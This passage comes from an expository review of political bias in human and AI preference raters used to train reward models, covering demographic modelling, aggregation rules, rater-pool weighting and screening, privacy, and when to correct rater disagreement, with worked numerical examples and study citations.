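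The slopes do change the size of the gaps between answers, which matters when a developer uses the rewards for training. Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, trained new policies on them with DPO, and reports that accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points for two models. It isn't clear that the rescaling caused these gains, because it keeps each rater's answers in the same order, so the uncorrected reward model should have produced the same labels.

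### Demographics as a substitute

Raj tested whether six characteristics explained the raters' slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only gender had a significant effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. This suggests that characteristics such as age, education and party don't predict raters' choices well enough to replace modelling each rater individually.

Raj lists political orientation among the six characteristics, but PRISM doesn't record it. The codebook that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) published in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* has questions on age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence, but none on politics. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study with some of the same participants, doesn't mention a politics question in its summary of the survey. Raj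 may have derived the variable from other data, such as participants' descriptions of their values, but doesn't explain how. The finding is therefore not usable evidence about politics. Even a sound version would reveal little about ideology, because slopes and offsets don't measure γ.

Other studies also found that demographics predict individuals poorly. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger et al., 2023) added layers for demographic groups to models that predict individual raters' toxicity labels, but this did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict individuals' ratings. Adding gender, age, race and education did not help significantly, while training on a rater's own past labels helped by a fairly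 large margin.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, however, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a network with several specialised parts, called experts. The network chooses which experts to use based on the text, the rater's learned vector and the rater's demographics. On a toxicity dataset of 107,620 comments, it predicted ratings better than every rival method in every demographic group. It did less well on a safety dataset where demographics mattered little.

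That result doesn't isolate the value of demographics, because the network also had a vector for each rater and a different structure from the models it was compared with. Demographics may also have been unusually useful on the toxicity data, where only 40% of raters overlapped between training and testing, compared with 85% or more in the other four datasets. A demographic profile gives a model some information about a rater whose labels are missing from the training data.

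Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for the mixed findings. They had language models predict which raters would find a post offensive, with and without the raters' demographic profiles. Profiles made little difference to predictions about individual raters. The models they trained had a balanced accuracy of 58.3% without profiles, and 58.0% or 56.5% with them, depending on the method. But when Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions for each post and compared the average with the share of raters who found it offensive, profiles cut the mean squared error from 0.120 to as little as 0.075.

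Averaging across raters largely cancels individual quirks but preserves differences between groups. Suppose conservatives choose answer A 55% of the time and liberals 45%. Knowing a rater's ideology improves the accuracy of guessing a single choice only from 50% to 55%, but the 10-point difference is easy to detect in a large sample. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement over a post.

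Demographics are therefore most useful as a starting point for raters with few labels. A developer can shrink each rater's estimate towards the average for their party instead of the pool average. Suppose γ averages +0.3 among liberals and −0.3 among conservatives, the two groups are equally large, and the variance within each is 0.16. The total variance is then 0.25, as before. Suppose also that a conservative has about four labels, which on their own give an estimate of −1. Shrinking this estimate towards the pool average of zero gives −0.20, and shrinking it towards the conservative average gives −0.40. Knowing the rater's party reduces the expected squared error from 0.20 to 0.14. For a rater with 40 labels, the reduction is only from 0.07 to 0.06.

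Party is itself a rough proxy, since raters' specific beliefs were the better predictor in the study by Sap and colleagues.

Some researchers skip training and give a language model the rater's profile in the prompt. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available characteristics, which included politics for two of their five tasks. On toxicity, Mistral did best with political affiliation and LGBTQ status, which raised its weighted kappa with the human raters from 0.276 to 0.323. Giving a model all eight characteristics was never best. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because eight characteristics make 255 combinations, and the best of so many will tend to look good by chance. On sentiment, the other task with political data, two of the five models did best with no profile.

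Prompting may also produce a caricature of the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models and found that demographic profiles tended to move predictions closer to majority groups' judgments and further from minority groups'. In one example, a comment criticised men for telling women what to do with their bodies. Asked to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose that option, one chose the middle of the scale, and one called it very offensive. The study didn't include political profiles, but a developer who asks a model to judge "as a conservative" should check its answers against those of real conservatives.

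### Combining the raters

A per-rater model produces many scores for each answer, but training a single policy for everyone requires one score per answer. Choosing how to combine the scores is partly a political decision. A developer who trains one reward model on pooled labels also makes that decision, perhaps without realising it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training acts like a Borda count. In the simple case where every pair of answers is compared equally often, the best-fitting model must match each answer's actual win rate, averaged over its opponents. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual average win rates, as a Borda count does.

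This can put an answer first even though most raters prefer another. Suppose raters compare a left-leaning answer L, a right-leaning answer R, and a weaker version of R. Suppose also that 60% of the raters are on the left, and that they prefer L to R and R to the weaker version. The other 40% prefer R to the weaker version and the weaker version to L.

| Answer | Wins against L | Wins against R | Wins against weak R | Average |
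|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| R | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Weak R | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward model ranks R first and predicts that L would beat R only 42% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer L. Without the weak answer, L would rank first. So the political lean of a pooled reward model can depend on which other answers are in the dataset, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same. A per-rater model can avoid this problem because it fits each rater's preferences before combining them.

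The developer can then combine the scores in several ways. In the next example, 70% of raters lean left (γ = 1) and 30% lean right (γ = −1), and three answers to the tax question differ in quality and slant:

| Answer | Quality | Slant | Left-leaning raters' score | Right-leaning raters' score | Average of the pool | Average of a balanced jury | Score from the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
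| For the rise | 1.0 | +1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | **1.4** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Against the rise | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | **1.2** | 0.2 |
| Both sides | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |

Each rule picks a different answer.

Averaging scores over the pool gives an answer's quality plus its slant times the pool's average γ. Here the average γ is 0.4, which is enough to put the left-leaning answer first. The average also gives more influence to consistent raters, because their choices imply larger gaps between answers. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same spread would remove that advantage, but it would also erase real differences in how strongly people feel. Comparisons alone can't separate consistency from strength of feeling. Sliders let raters express intensity directly, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders make scores harder to compare between people.

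In jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022), the developer specifies what kinds of people should sit on a jury. The system fills the seats with raters who fit, predicts how each would judge the answer, and combines the predicted judgments into a verdict. In the table, half the jurors lean left and half lean right, so their ideology weights cancel and the average equals the answer's quality. Balancing a jury this way is equivalent to correcting for ideology with the midpoint between the two groups as neutral. A jury with a different mix would have a different neutral point.

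The method also depends on predicting individual jurors accurately, and that accuracy varies. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, jury learning often ranked second among the methods tested, but it did much worse on the toxicity data.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed to protect the worst-off group. It sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and tunes the policy to raise the lowest group average reward. If the developer had to pick one answer from the table, this rule would select the one that gives both sides, even though it has the lowest quality. But a policy can vary its answers. If it argued for the rise half the time and against it the other half, both groups would get an average reward of 1.1, compared with 0.6 from the balanced answer. Without a strong penalty for drifting from the original model,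 tuning would therefore favour a chatbot that gives one-sided answers at random.

The worst-off rule also has a technical problem, because comparisons fix only the gaps between scores. Adding 1 to every score from the right-leaning group would fit that group's labels equally well. The lower of the two groups' scores would then be 1.0 for the answer in favour of the rise, 0.6 for the balanced answer and 0.2 for the answer against the rise, so the answer in favour would win. The averages would still rank the answers in the same order. To use the worst-off rule, a developer first has to decide what counts as equally well off, perhaps by setting each group's average reward under the starting model to zero.

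### Raters' privacy

Estimated ideology weights are a record of workers' politics, including those of workers who declined to state them. People often don't want to share this information. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014), which studies how to prevent such inferences, notes that fewer than 1% of Facebook users disclosed their political views in their public profiles. It assumes that someone's ratings of television shows can reveal which party they support. Choices between political answers presumably reveal more.

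Shrinkage doesn't solve this problem. If γ and its estimation errors are normally distributed with the variances used earlier, an estimate from 40 labels puts a rater on the correct side of the pool average about 82% of the time, and one from four labels does so about 65% of the time. An employer could use such estimates to drop workers with unwelcome views, and a leak could expose workers to harassment. European Union data protection law treats political opinions as a special category of data, which organisations generally can't process without a specific justification such as explicit consent.

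Some designs require the developer to keep less information about raters than others. With the quality-plus-slant model, the developer needs each rater's γ during training but can delete it afterwards, because θ(x) scores new answers without it. The mean and variance of γ are enough for a public report on the pool. Jury learning requires a model of every potential juror for as long as the system is in use.

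## Choosing and weighting the rater pool

Developers can also keep an ordinary reward model and change whose labels it learns from, or how much each label counts. This takes less modelling than estimating every rater's γ, but the developer has to know who the raters are and decide whom they should represent.

### Who the raters are

The most detailed descriptions of commercial raters date from 2022. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what five companies had published about how they tune six model families. OpenAI found its 40 or so InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. About 53% of the contractors were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university education. Anthropic's raters at the time all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. Neither company reported its raters'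 politics.

Later documents contain much less about raters. Chalkidis found nothing about the hiring or background of raters for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without reporting how many people made them. Google considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, but it isn't clear whether preference rating is one of them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Stanford CRFM's yearly scorecard of AI developers, found that companies disclosed little about how they acquire training data. The average overall transparency score was 40 out of 100 in 2025, significantly lower than the year before (Stanford University, 2025).

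Researchers who release public datasets are more open about their raters. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. They included samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the Community Alignment project, the polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries, but the labels in the dataset come from 3,603 other people, whom a data-labelling company recruited.

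| Pool | Raters | Matched on | Political views |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | No reported quotas | Not reported |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 US crowdworkers | No reported quotas | Not reported |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the UK and US samples | Not recorded |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 | Recorded, not matched |
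| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 people in the US and Britain | Age, ethnicity and politics | Recorded and matched |

Balancing the raters demographically did little to balance them politically in Community Alignment. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 27% of the Italian raters placed themselves on the left and 9% on the right, although Italy had a right-wing government at the time. In the subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, the split was still 24% to 10%. In Brazil it was 36% to 20% before balancing and 37% to 20% after. In France, 42% of raters either declined to answer or said they didn't think of themselves in left-right terms, so a developer balancing the pool politically would have to guess where they belong.

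The dataset is also less useful for political questions than its size suggests. The researchers used a language model to draft the prompts that many raters would label, and told it to avoid politics. Most political prompts therefore probably come from individual raters, and few of these prompts will have labels from raters on both political sides.

### Quotas and weights

A quota fixes the mix of raters before they start work. A developer who wants an even split stops accepting left-leaning raters once they fill half the places. Post-stratification weights correct the mix afterwards. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool, and training multiplies the loss for each label by the rater's weight.

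In the earlier 70/30 pool, the left-framed answer won 65% of comparisons, with left-leaning raters choosing it 80% of the time and right-leaning raters 30%. To count both sides equally, the developer gives each left-leaning rater a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and each right-leaning rater a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. The left-framed answer then wins

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

or 55% of the weighted comparisons. The reward gap falls from 0.62 to 0.20. Starting from an even split, a policy tuned at β = 0.1 would give the left-framed answer 88% of the time instead of 99.8%.

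Weighting makes the estimates noisier, because the result depends more on fewer people. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 labels from the 70/30 pool, this is 840, or 84% of the actual number. The loss grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided:

| Pool, left to right | Weight of a left-leaning rater | Weight of a right-leaning rater | Effective size of 1,000 labels |
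|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 840 |
| 80:20 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 640 |
| 90:10 | 0.56 | 5.00 | 360 |
| 95:5 | 0.53 | 10.00 | 190 |

Even these figures are optimistic because they treat every label as independent. If each rater gives 20 labels, the 50 right-leaning labels in the last row come from two or three people, whose personal quirks would make up half of the result. Quotas avoid this problem but make recruitment slower and more expensive.

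Weighting by party, age and education together is difficult when some combinations have almost no raters. Pollsters often use raking instead, which adjusts the weights to match the target population on one characteristic at a time and repeats until all the characteristics match. They may also cap the largest weights, which reduces noise but leaves some imbalance.

Most prompts have nothing to do with politics, so a developer could save money by using a balanced panel only for contested topics. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an OpenAI labelling website that could support this, because each rater had a profile that let the researchers assign different comparisons to different people. The panel also has to be balanced within each topic. If left-leaning raters label all the tax questions and right-leaning raters label all the immigration questions, the pool is balanced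 overall, but the reward model may learn to lean left on taxes and right on immigration.

### Political balance and neutrality

The weighted pool still prefers the left-framed answer, even though the two answers are equally good, because left-leaning raters choose their side's answer 80% of the time and right-leaning raters choose theirs 70% of the time. For an even result on this question, the developer would need a pool that is 40% left-leaning and 60% right-leaning. The required mix might be the reverse on a question where right-leaning raters have the stronger preference, so no single mix would produce neutral labels on every topic.

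Aiming for a 50% result on every question could also do harm. Suppose the left-leaning and right-leaning raters had equally strong preferences, but the left-framed answer was better by 0.27. The raters would make the same choices, and the remaining preference for the left-framed answer would reflect its quality. Telling these cases apart requires an anchor.

Political balance and neutrality are therefore different targets. Balance gives each side equal weight, whereas neutrality means that an answer's slant doesn't affect its rating. Balance is easier to check and to explain to the public, but a developer who achieves it shouldn't describe the resulting labels as neutral.

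Balancing a rater pool also requires choosing which population it should represent. PRISM's British and American samples match the census, while Community Alignment's samples were designed to match the age, gender and education of people who use generative AI in each country. A company could defend either choice. An even split between Democrats and Republicans would make little sense for users in Germany. A pool that represented the whole world would give raters in India and China more than a third of the votes, even on a question about Danish taxes.

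For questions about one country's policies, that country's adults seem the best target population, since they live with the policies whether or not they use the product. A global developer would then need a separate panel for each country and a reward model that takes the country into account, because otherwise training would average the panels together.

Average results for a population can conceal worse results for groups within it. Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting small samples of PRISM participants choose one chatbot for everybody. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a chatbot that people rated poorly. For the American population as a whole, chatbots chosen by samples of 100 white participants did at least as well as those chosen by representative samples, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular chatbot had only a 45% chance of being an American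 participant's first choice when shown alongside others.

Raters in a balanced pool also need to choose between answers that express different values. The Community Alignment paper found that when models wrote four answers to the same prompt independently, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority. When each model was asked to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The researchers then trained a small Llama model to prefer traditional answers, using GPT-4o to pick the more traditional answer to each PRISM prompt. The model was more traditional than before training in 56% of comparisons when trained on PRISM's original answers, and in 81% when trained on the more diverse ones. The same problem would arise if conservative raters had to choose between four liberal answers, although the traditional–secular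 divide is not the same as the left–right one.

### People the quotas miss

Quotas on age and gender can leave large political differences between pools. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used two samples of Twitter users, both about 52% male, with median ages of 37 and 34. The first sample, which the researchers stratified by party, was 38% Democratic and 31% Republican. The second was 52% Democratic and 12% Republican.

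Adding party to the quotas would fix those totals, but not differences within each party. If the few Republicans in a pool are mostly moderates, giving them more weight just increases the influence of moderates. The work also attracts some people more than others. Community Alignment's raters had to read instructions in English in every country, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Among the American raters, 77% had completed post-secondary education.

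Screening can select for opinions. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of texts and compared the candidates' labels with their own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on flagging sensitive speech and on ranking answers. This probably removed careless candidates. It may also have removed careful ones who disagreed with the researchers, since Sap and colleagues found that people's beliefs affect what they find offensive.

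For example, suppose left-leaning candidates agree with the researchers on 80% of test items and right-leaning candidates agree on 70%. On a 20-item test with a pass mark of 15, about 80% of left-leaning candidates pass, compared with 42% of right-leaning candidates. If the candidates are evenly split, the pool is 66% left-leaning. A longer test makes this worse because it measures the difference more precisely. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, the pool would be about 85% left-leaning.

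Quality control can have a similar effect once the work begins. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement between raters and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that select "super raters", for instance those with high agreement. In the 70/30 pool, a left-leaning rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on 59% of pairs like the tax question, and a right-leaning rater on 44%. If the developer drops the raters who agree least, most of those dropped will be right-leaning, and the higher agreement among the remaining raters will look like an improvement in quality.

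A developer can avoid this by measuring agreement only on pairs without political content, or by comparing raters with others of similar politics. Community Alignment used attention tests that raters of any politics should pass, because only one answer was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The project also removed people whose written explanations were repeatedly poor, which could work against less educated raters. In total, it dropped more than 350 people for failing multiple checks.

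Some raters also leave, which can shift the pool's political balance. *PRISM-X* re-recruited 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants (35%) after two years. If 40% of left-leaning participants and 30% of right-leaning ones had come back, an evenly split group would have become 57% left-leaning. Recording raters' politics at the start lets a developer check for such shifts at each stage, from application to the final label.

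### Beliefs and instructions

Changing the pool does little if the tilt comes from the instructions, as with the earlier guideline that favoured answers about public services. If that guideline led left-leaning raters to choose the left-framed answer 90% of the time and right-leaning raters 85%, a balanced pool would choose it 87.5% of the time, compared with 55% without the guideline. Having a random subset of raters do the task without the guideline would reveal this difference. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters in that subset would show how much their own beliefs affect their choices.

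Developers have given raters very different amounts of freedom. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Anthropic mostly let its early raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so their beliefs could affect the labels more. Alibaba's criteria for Qwen 2.5 included "debiasing". Of the projects that Chalkidis surveyed, only InstructGPT published its full guidelines.

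The most openly political rater instructions to become public are those reported at xAI, the company behind Grok. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that, in training documents, xAI told its "tutors", the workers who write and judge answers, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Left-leaning and conservative tutors who followed such instructions might produce the same labels, so the labels would reveal little about the tutors' own politics. The instructions also don't determine how the finished model behaves, since Americans in the Model Slant survey later perceived Grok as left-leaning.

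Another approach is to ask raters to consider how their own background affects their judgments. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026) tried this with 30 crowdworkers and interviewed five of them afterwards. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. They also highlighted the passages that mattered, tagged them with parts of their identity and explained why.

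The parts of a worker's identity that mattered changed with the text. One worker tagged gender for the job advertisement and ethnicity for the beauty advertisement, a difference that a fixed demographic profile would miss. Another first called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. But some workers gave answers of only a word or two, and others found it painful to revisit discrimination or uncomfortable to think about their own privilege.

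Arzberger and colleagues wanted to make raters' perspectives visible rather than remove them, and they didn't test whether reflection changes political bias. Their 11 identity labels included class and religion but not political beliefs, although workers could add their own labels, and one added feminism. Reflection might help raters notice that they are rewarding an answer for its politics, but it might also encourage them to judge as members of a group, which would increase γ. A developer could test this by asking a random half of the raters to reflect and comparing the two halves' choices on the same political pairs. The study's task took an average of 32 minutes for two short texts, so it would probably suit only a small set of contested prompts.

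### AI raters in the pool

The make-up of the human pool matters less if AI does most of the rating. Chalkidis notes that most of the tuning data for some recent models, including Llama 3, is already model-generated. AI raters are cheap, don't tire and apply the same guidelines to millions of answers, so adding many of them is a tempting way to balance a pool.

Adding raters helps most when their errors are independent, because averaging reduces each rater's individual errors but not any lean the raters share. If the errors of any two AI raters have a correlation of 0.6, nine raters provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as 1.7.

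In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place Middle Eastern and North African parties on political scales. The models agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86). Gara stresses that this shows only that the measurement is repeatable, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake that comparing them would not reveal. In a small pilot, placements changed more when a model scored the parties again from cited documents than when a different model scored them.

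Written instructions also changed the models' scores by an average of 1.8 points on a 21-point scale and brought two raters' scores closer together. Gara takes this as evidence that the definitions clarified the scale, because an arbitrary change would have moved the scores without increasing agreement. That seems too generous, since a clear but slanted definition could also increase agreement by shifting all the models' scores in the same direction.

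*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models share blind spots in tasks closer to preference rating. The study compared four small Llama and Qwen models with human raters on four sets of online messages. The models showed a consistent pattern of mismatch with particular demographic groups, which Lai and colleagues think probably comes from pretraining data. The study didn't examine political groups, and larger models may differ.

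Giving AI raters different personas doesn't reliably restore the missing variety. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o judge chatbots while playing each of the 530 returning participants. The simulated participants ranked the chatbots in roughly the same overall order as the real ones, but they differed much less from one another. They were also much worse at reproducing people's individual judgments than people were at repeating their own, and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. A balanced pool of simulated liberals and conservatives could still mostly reflect one model's views.

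Adding AI raters can undo the balancing of a human pool. Suppose a balanced human pool chooses the left-framed answer 55% of the time and a group of AI raters chooses it 75% of the time. If each supplies half the labels, the answer wins 65% of comparisons, as it did in the original 70/30 pool. Counting the whole AI group as a single rater would be safer on political pairs. Alongside 100 human raters, it would move the result only from 55% to 55.2%. Developers could still use AI raters more heavily on pairs whose answers have the same slant, because a shared political lean affects both answers equally.

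## Telling rater bias from legitimate disagreement

Anchors, weights and per-rater models can all reduce the effect of raters' politics on a reward model. Whether a developer should use them depends on why the raters disagree. The case for correction has three premises:

1. The label should measure a construct that the developer has stated, such as accuracy.
2. The difference between raters lies outside that construct.
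3. Removing the difference brings the score closer to the construct.

Exam boards can usually defend all three premises. The examiners in the German language test were trained and used set criteria, and nobody wants a candidate's level to depend on who marked the essay. Raters who compare two chatbot answers often have neither training nor a rubric, so each premise is easier to dispute in their case.

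### Whether the label has a construct

If a developer asks people which answer they prefer, a conservative who picks the conservative answer has done the task correctly, so the label has no error to remove. If the developer later decides that the labels should have measured accuracy, they are changing the question after people have answered it.

Some developers have come closer to exam conditions than others. In a 2019 project, OpenAI's researchers gave raters instructions and about 100 of the researchers' own example comparisons, and for InstructGPT they answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. But the InstructGPT instructions told raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply the company's idea of these words, the community's or their own. If raters choose differently,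 some of the disagreement that looks like ideology comes from their answering different questions.

A developer can avoid much of this by stating in advance what the ratings are meant to measure and asking about one quality at a time. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of quality, with its own raters and its own way of combining their labels. Checking a medication dose requires people with relevant knowledge, while judging offensiveness requires a sample of the community. A single verdict can also hide mixed judgments about the same answer. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, participants labeled 20.8% of the answers they called emotionally aware as toxic too.

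Separate labels don't remove the politics entirely, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone. Coyne accepts this but points out that any single reward score already contains such a weighting.

They also don't help with existing datasets that record only which answer people preferred. A developer can still adjust those labels, but should describe the adjustment as a new policy, since the raters made no mistake.

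### Whether the difference lies outside the construct

Even with a stated construct, a gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters isn't automatically bias. People with different politics often have different lives and so know different things, and removing a gap that arises this way would discard knowledge. For example, a rater who has run a small business may notice a mistake about payroll tax that others miss. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites a study of gang-related tweets in which specialists who knew the community's language made better-informed judgments than raters without that background.

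A developer can often find out whether raters disagree because some of them lack information by giving all of them that information and asking again. Suppose 70% of left-leaning raters and 40% of right-leaning raters call a comment offensive. After both groups read a note explaining a term in the comment, the figures become 72% and 62%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, so two-thirds of it came from a difference in knowledge. Fleisig and colleagues also cite a study in which raters were less likely to find a text in African American English offensive if the researchers had told them the dialect.

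The remaining 10 points probably reflect values. Those values are irrelevant if the label is supposed to measure accuracy, but they are part of what it should capture if it is supposed to measure what a community finds offensive. The test also requires a fair note, since a slanted one could close the gap by persuading people.

### Whether removing it helps

A correction can make scores worse even when the difference is bias, because the developer has to estimate its size. Suppose raters' politics add 0.3 to a reward gap. Leaving the gap alone gives a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. If the developer's estimate of the bias is right on average but has a standard error of 0.4, subtracting the whole estimate gives an expected squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. With shrinkage, the developer would subtract only 36% of the estimate, and the expected squared error would be about 0.06.

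In practice, developers can answer this objection by holding out some anchor items, such as pairs that fact-checkers have judged, and using the correction only if it brings the scores closer to those anchors. If a construct has no outside check, a developer can't show that the correction helped.

Developers also remove disagreement more crudely by combining each answer's ratings before training. In their third experiment, Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling the ratings. They used DPO to tune seven models on toxicity ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

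| What the researchers did with the ratings | Ratings left for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Kept them all | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Averaged them for each answer | About 1,760 | 0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | About 1,760 | 0.158 |
| Picked one rater's rating | About 1,760 | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | About 260 answers | 0.039 |

All counts in the middle column except the first are estimates based on the size of the dataset. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority views.

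However, the poor result for full consensus may just reflect a lack of data. According to the paper's supplement, requiring full consensus left fewer training examples. The loss must have been severe, because participants disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of answers. DPO also needs two answers to the same prompt, and if unanimous answers were scattered at random, both answers in a pair would qualify only about 2% of the time.

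Averaging and majority voting make a fairer comparison, since both leave one rating per answer. Averaging did much better, and almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also erases the disagreement. Majority voting may have done badly because about three raters using a five-point scale often produce no majority. Ratings of 1, 4 and 5 have none, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so the label was one person's rating. That would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. Averaging uses all three ratings and gives a label of 3 after rounding.

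The experiment is therefore good evidence for using all the ratings, but weak evidence that minority views in particular improved the models. It also used a single standard for every model, lower toxicity according to one AI judge, which is poorly suited to testing the value of having several standards. A better version would train on equal numbers of pairs and ask people from each group to judge the results.

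### A claim that someone can check

Suppose a developer asks raters which of two answers about who won the 2020 US presidential election is more accurate. Suppose also that 90% of Democratic raters choose the answer that says Joe Biden won, but only 50% of Republican raters do. The official results show that Biden won, so the developer should remove the partisan difference. Democrats will be wrong more often on other claims, and the same rule applies there.

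The developer should use the checked fact as the label, because balancing the pool is not enough. An even mix of these raters picks the correct answer 70% of the time, and there is no particular reason to think the midpoint between the parties is true.

Majority voting is a reasonable way to settle factual questions if raters are usually right and make independent mistakes. When each of 11 raters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 75% of the time. But if a political belief lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, and adding more raters with the same belief lowers that further.

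Coyne uses the same election to ask whether a chatbot should name the winner or decline to answer. In Coyne's view, a representative sample of the public should decide, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy even when the fact is clear. That seems too accepting of refusal, since a vote doesn't help a user who wanted the answer. A developer who agrees with Coyne can still collect separate labels for whether an answer is accurate and whether the chatbot should refuse, so that the vote on refusing doesn't affect the accuracy score.

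Many political claims are less clear-cut. For example, economists still disagree about how much minimum-wage rises reduce employment. An accurate answer includes that disagreement, and partisan raters on either side who reward a confident answer are making the same mistake.

### The tone of an answer on abortion

Suppose two answers explain a country's abortion law equally accurately. One is warm and says "unborn child", while the other is clinical and says "fetus". Half the raters choose the first answer 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20%.

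Over the whole pool, each answer wins half the comparisons, so the reward model scores the two wordings equally. It does this even though the wording matters to nearly every rater. The policy will then tend to keep whichever wording the starting model used.

The developer should keep this difference in the data, because no outside standard makes either group wrong, but it doesn't have to follow the raters. Coyne argues that companies have a claim to decide their products' style, because they own the products and their reputations are at stake, but that the public should make politically controversial choices. The wording here involves both style and politics, so a developer could reasonably set how warm the chatbot sounds and let users decide which loaded terms it uses.

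Raters may not hold such preferences steadily, so it helps to check. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a PRISM participant who gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scores of 87 and 54 on different occasions. Both scores make sense, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms from whatever seems important at the time. They recommend improving the question and treating the existing labels with caution.

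### A slur against the rater's own group

Suppose 10 of 100 raters belong to the group that a slur targets. Eight of the 10 find an answer containing the slur offensive, and so do 18 of the other 90. Only 26% of all raters find it offensive, so a majority vote would record the answer as inoffensive. The developer should store the two groups' figures, 80% and 20%, separately.

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for paying special attention to the targeted group: its members suffer the harm, and they probably know most about it. A developer can test whether the members simply know more by giving other raters the same facts and seeing whether they come closer to the members' view. If the members count for more because they suffer the harm, the developer has to defend giving them a greater say as a matter of fairness.

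An ordinary rater pool contains few members of any one minority, so Fleisig and colleagues built a system to predict how those members would rate a comment. One model, based on GPT-2, predicts which groups a comment may harm. A second, based on RoBERTa, predicts how offensive a particular rater will find the comment. Its inputs are the comment, a description of the rater's demographics, and the rater's answers to a short survey about their experience of online content. Together, the two models estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment.

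On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. Across all raters, using either the survey or demographics reduced the error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and using both reduced it to 0.69. A model that used only race, social media use and whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem also had an error of 0.79. Developers might therefore not need to ask raters about their religion, sexuality or politics.

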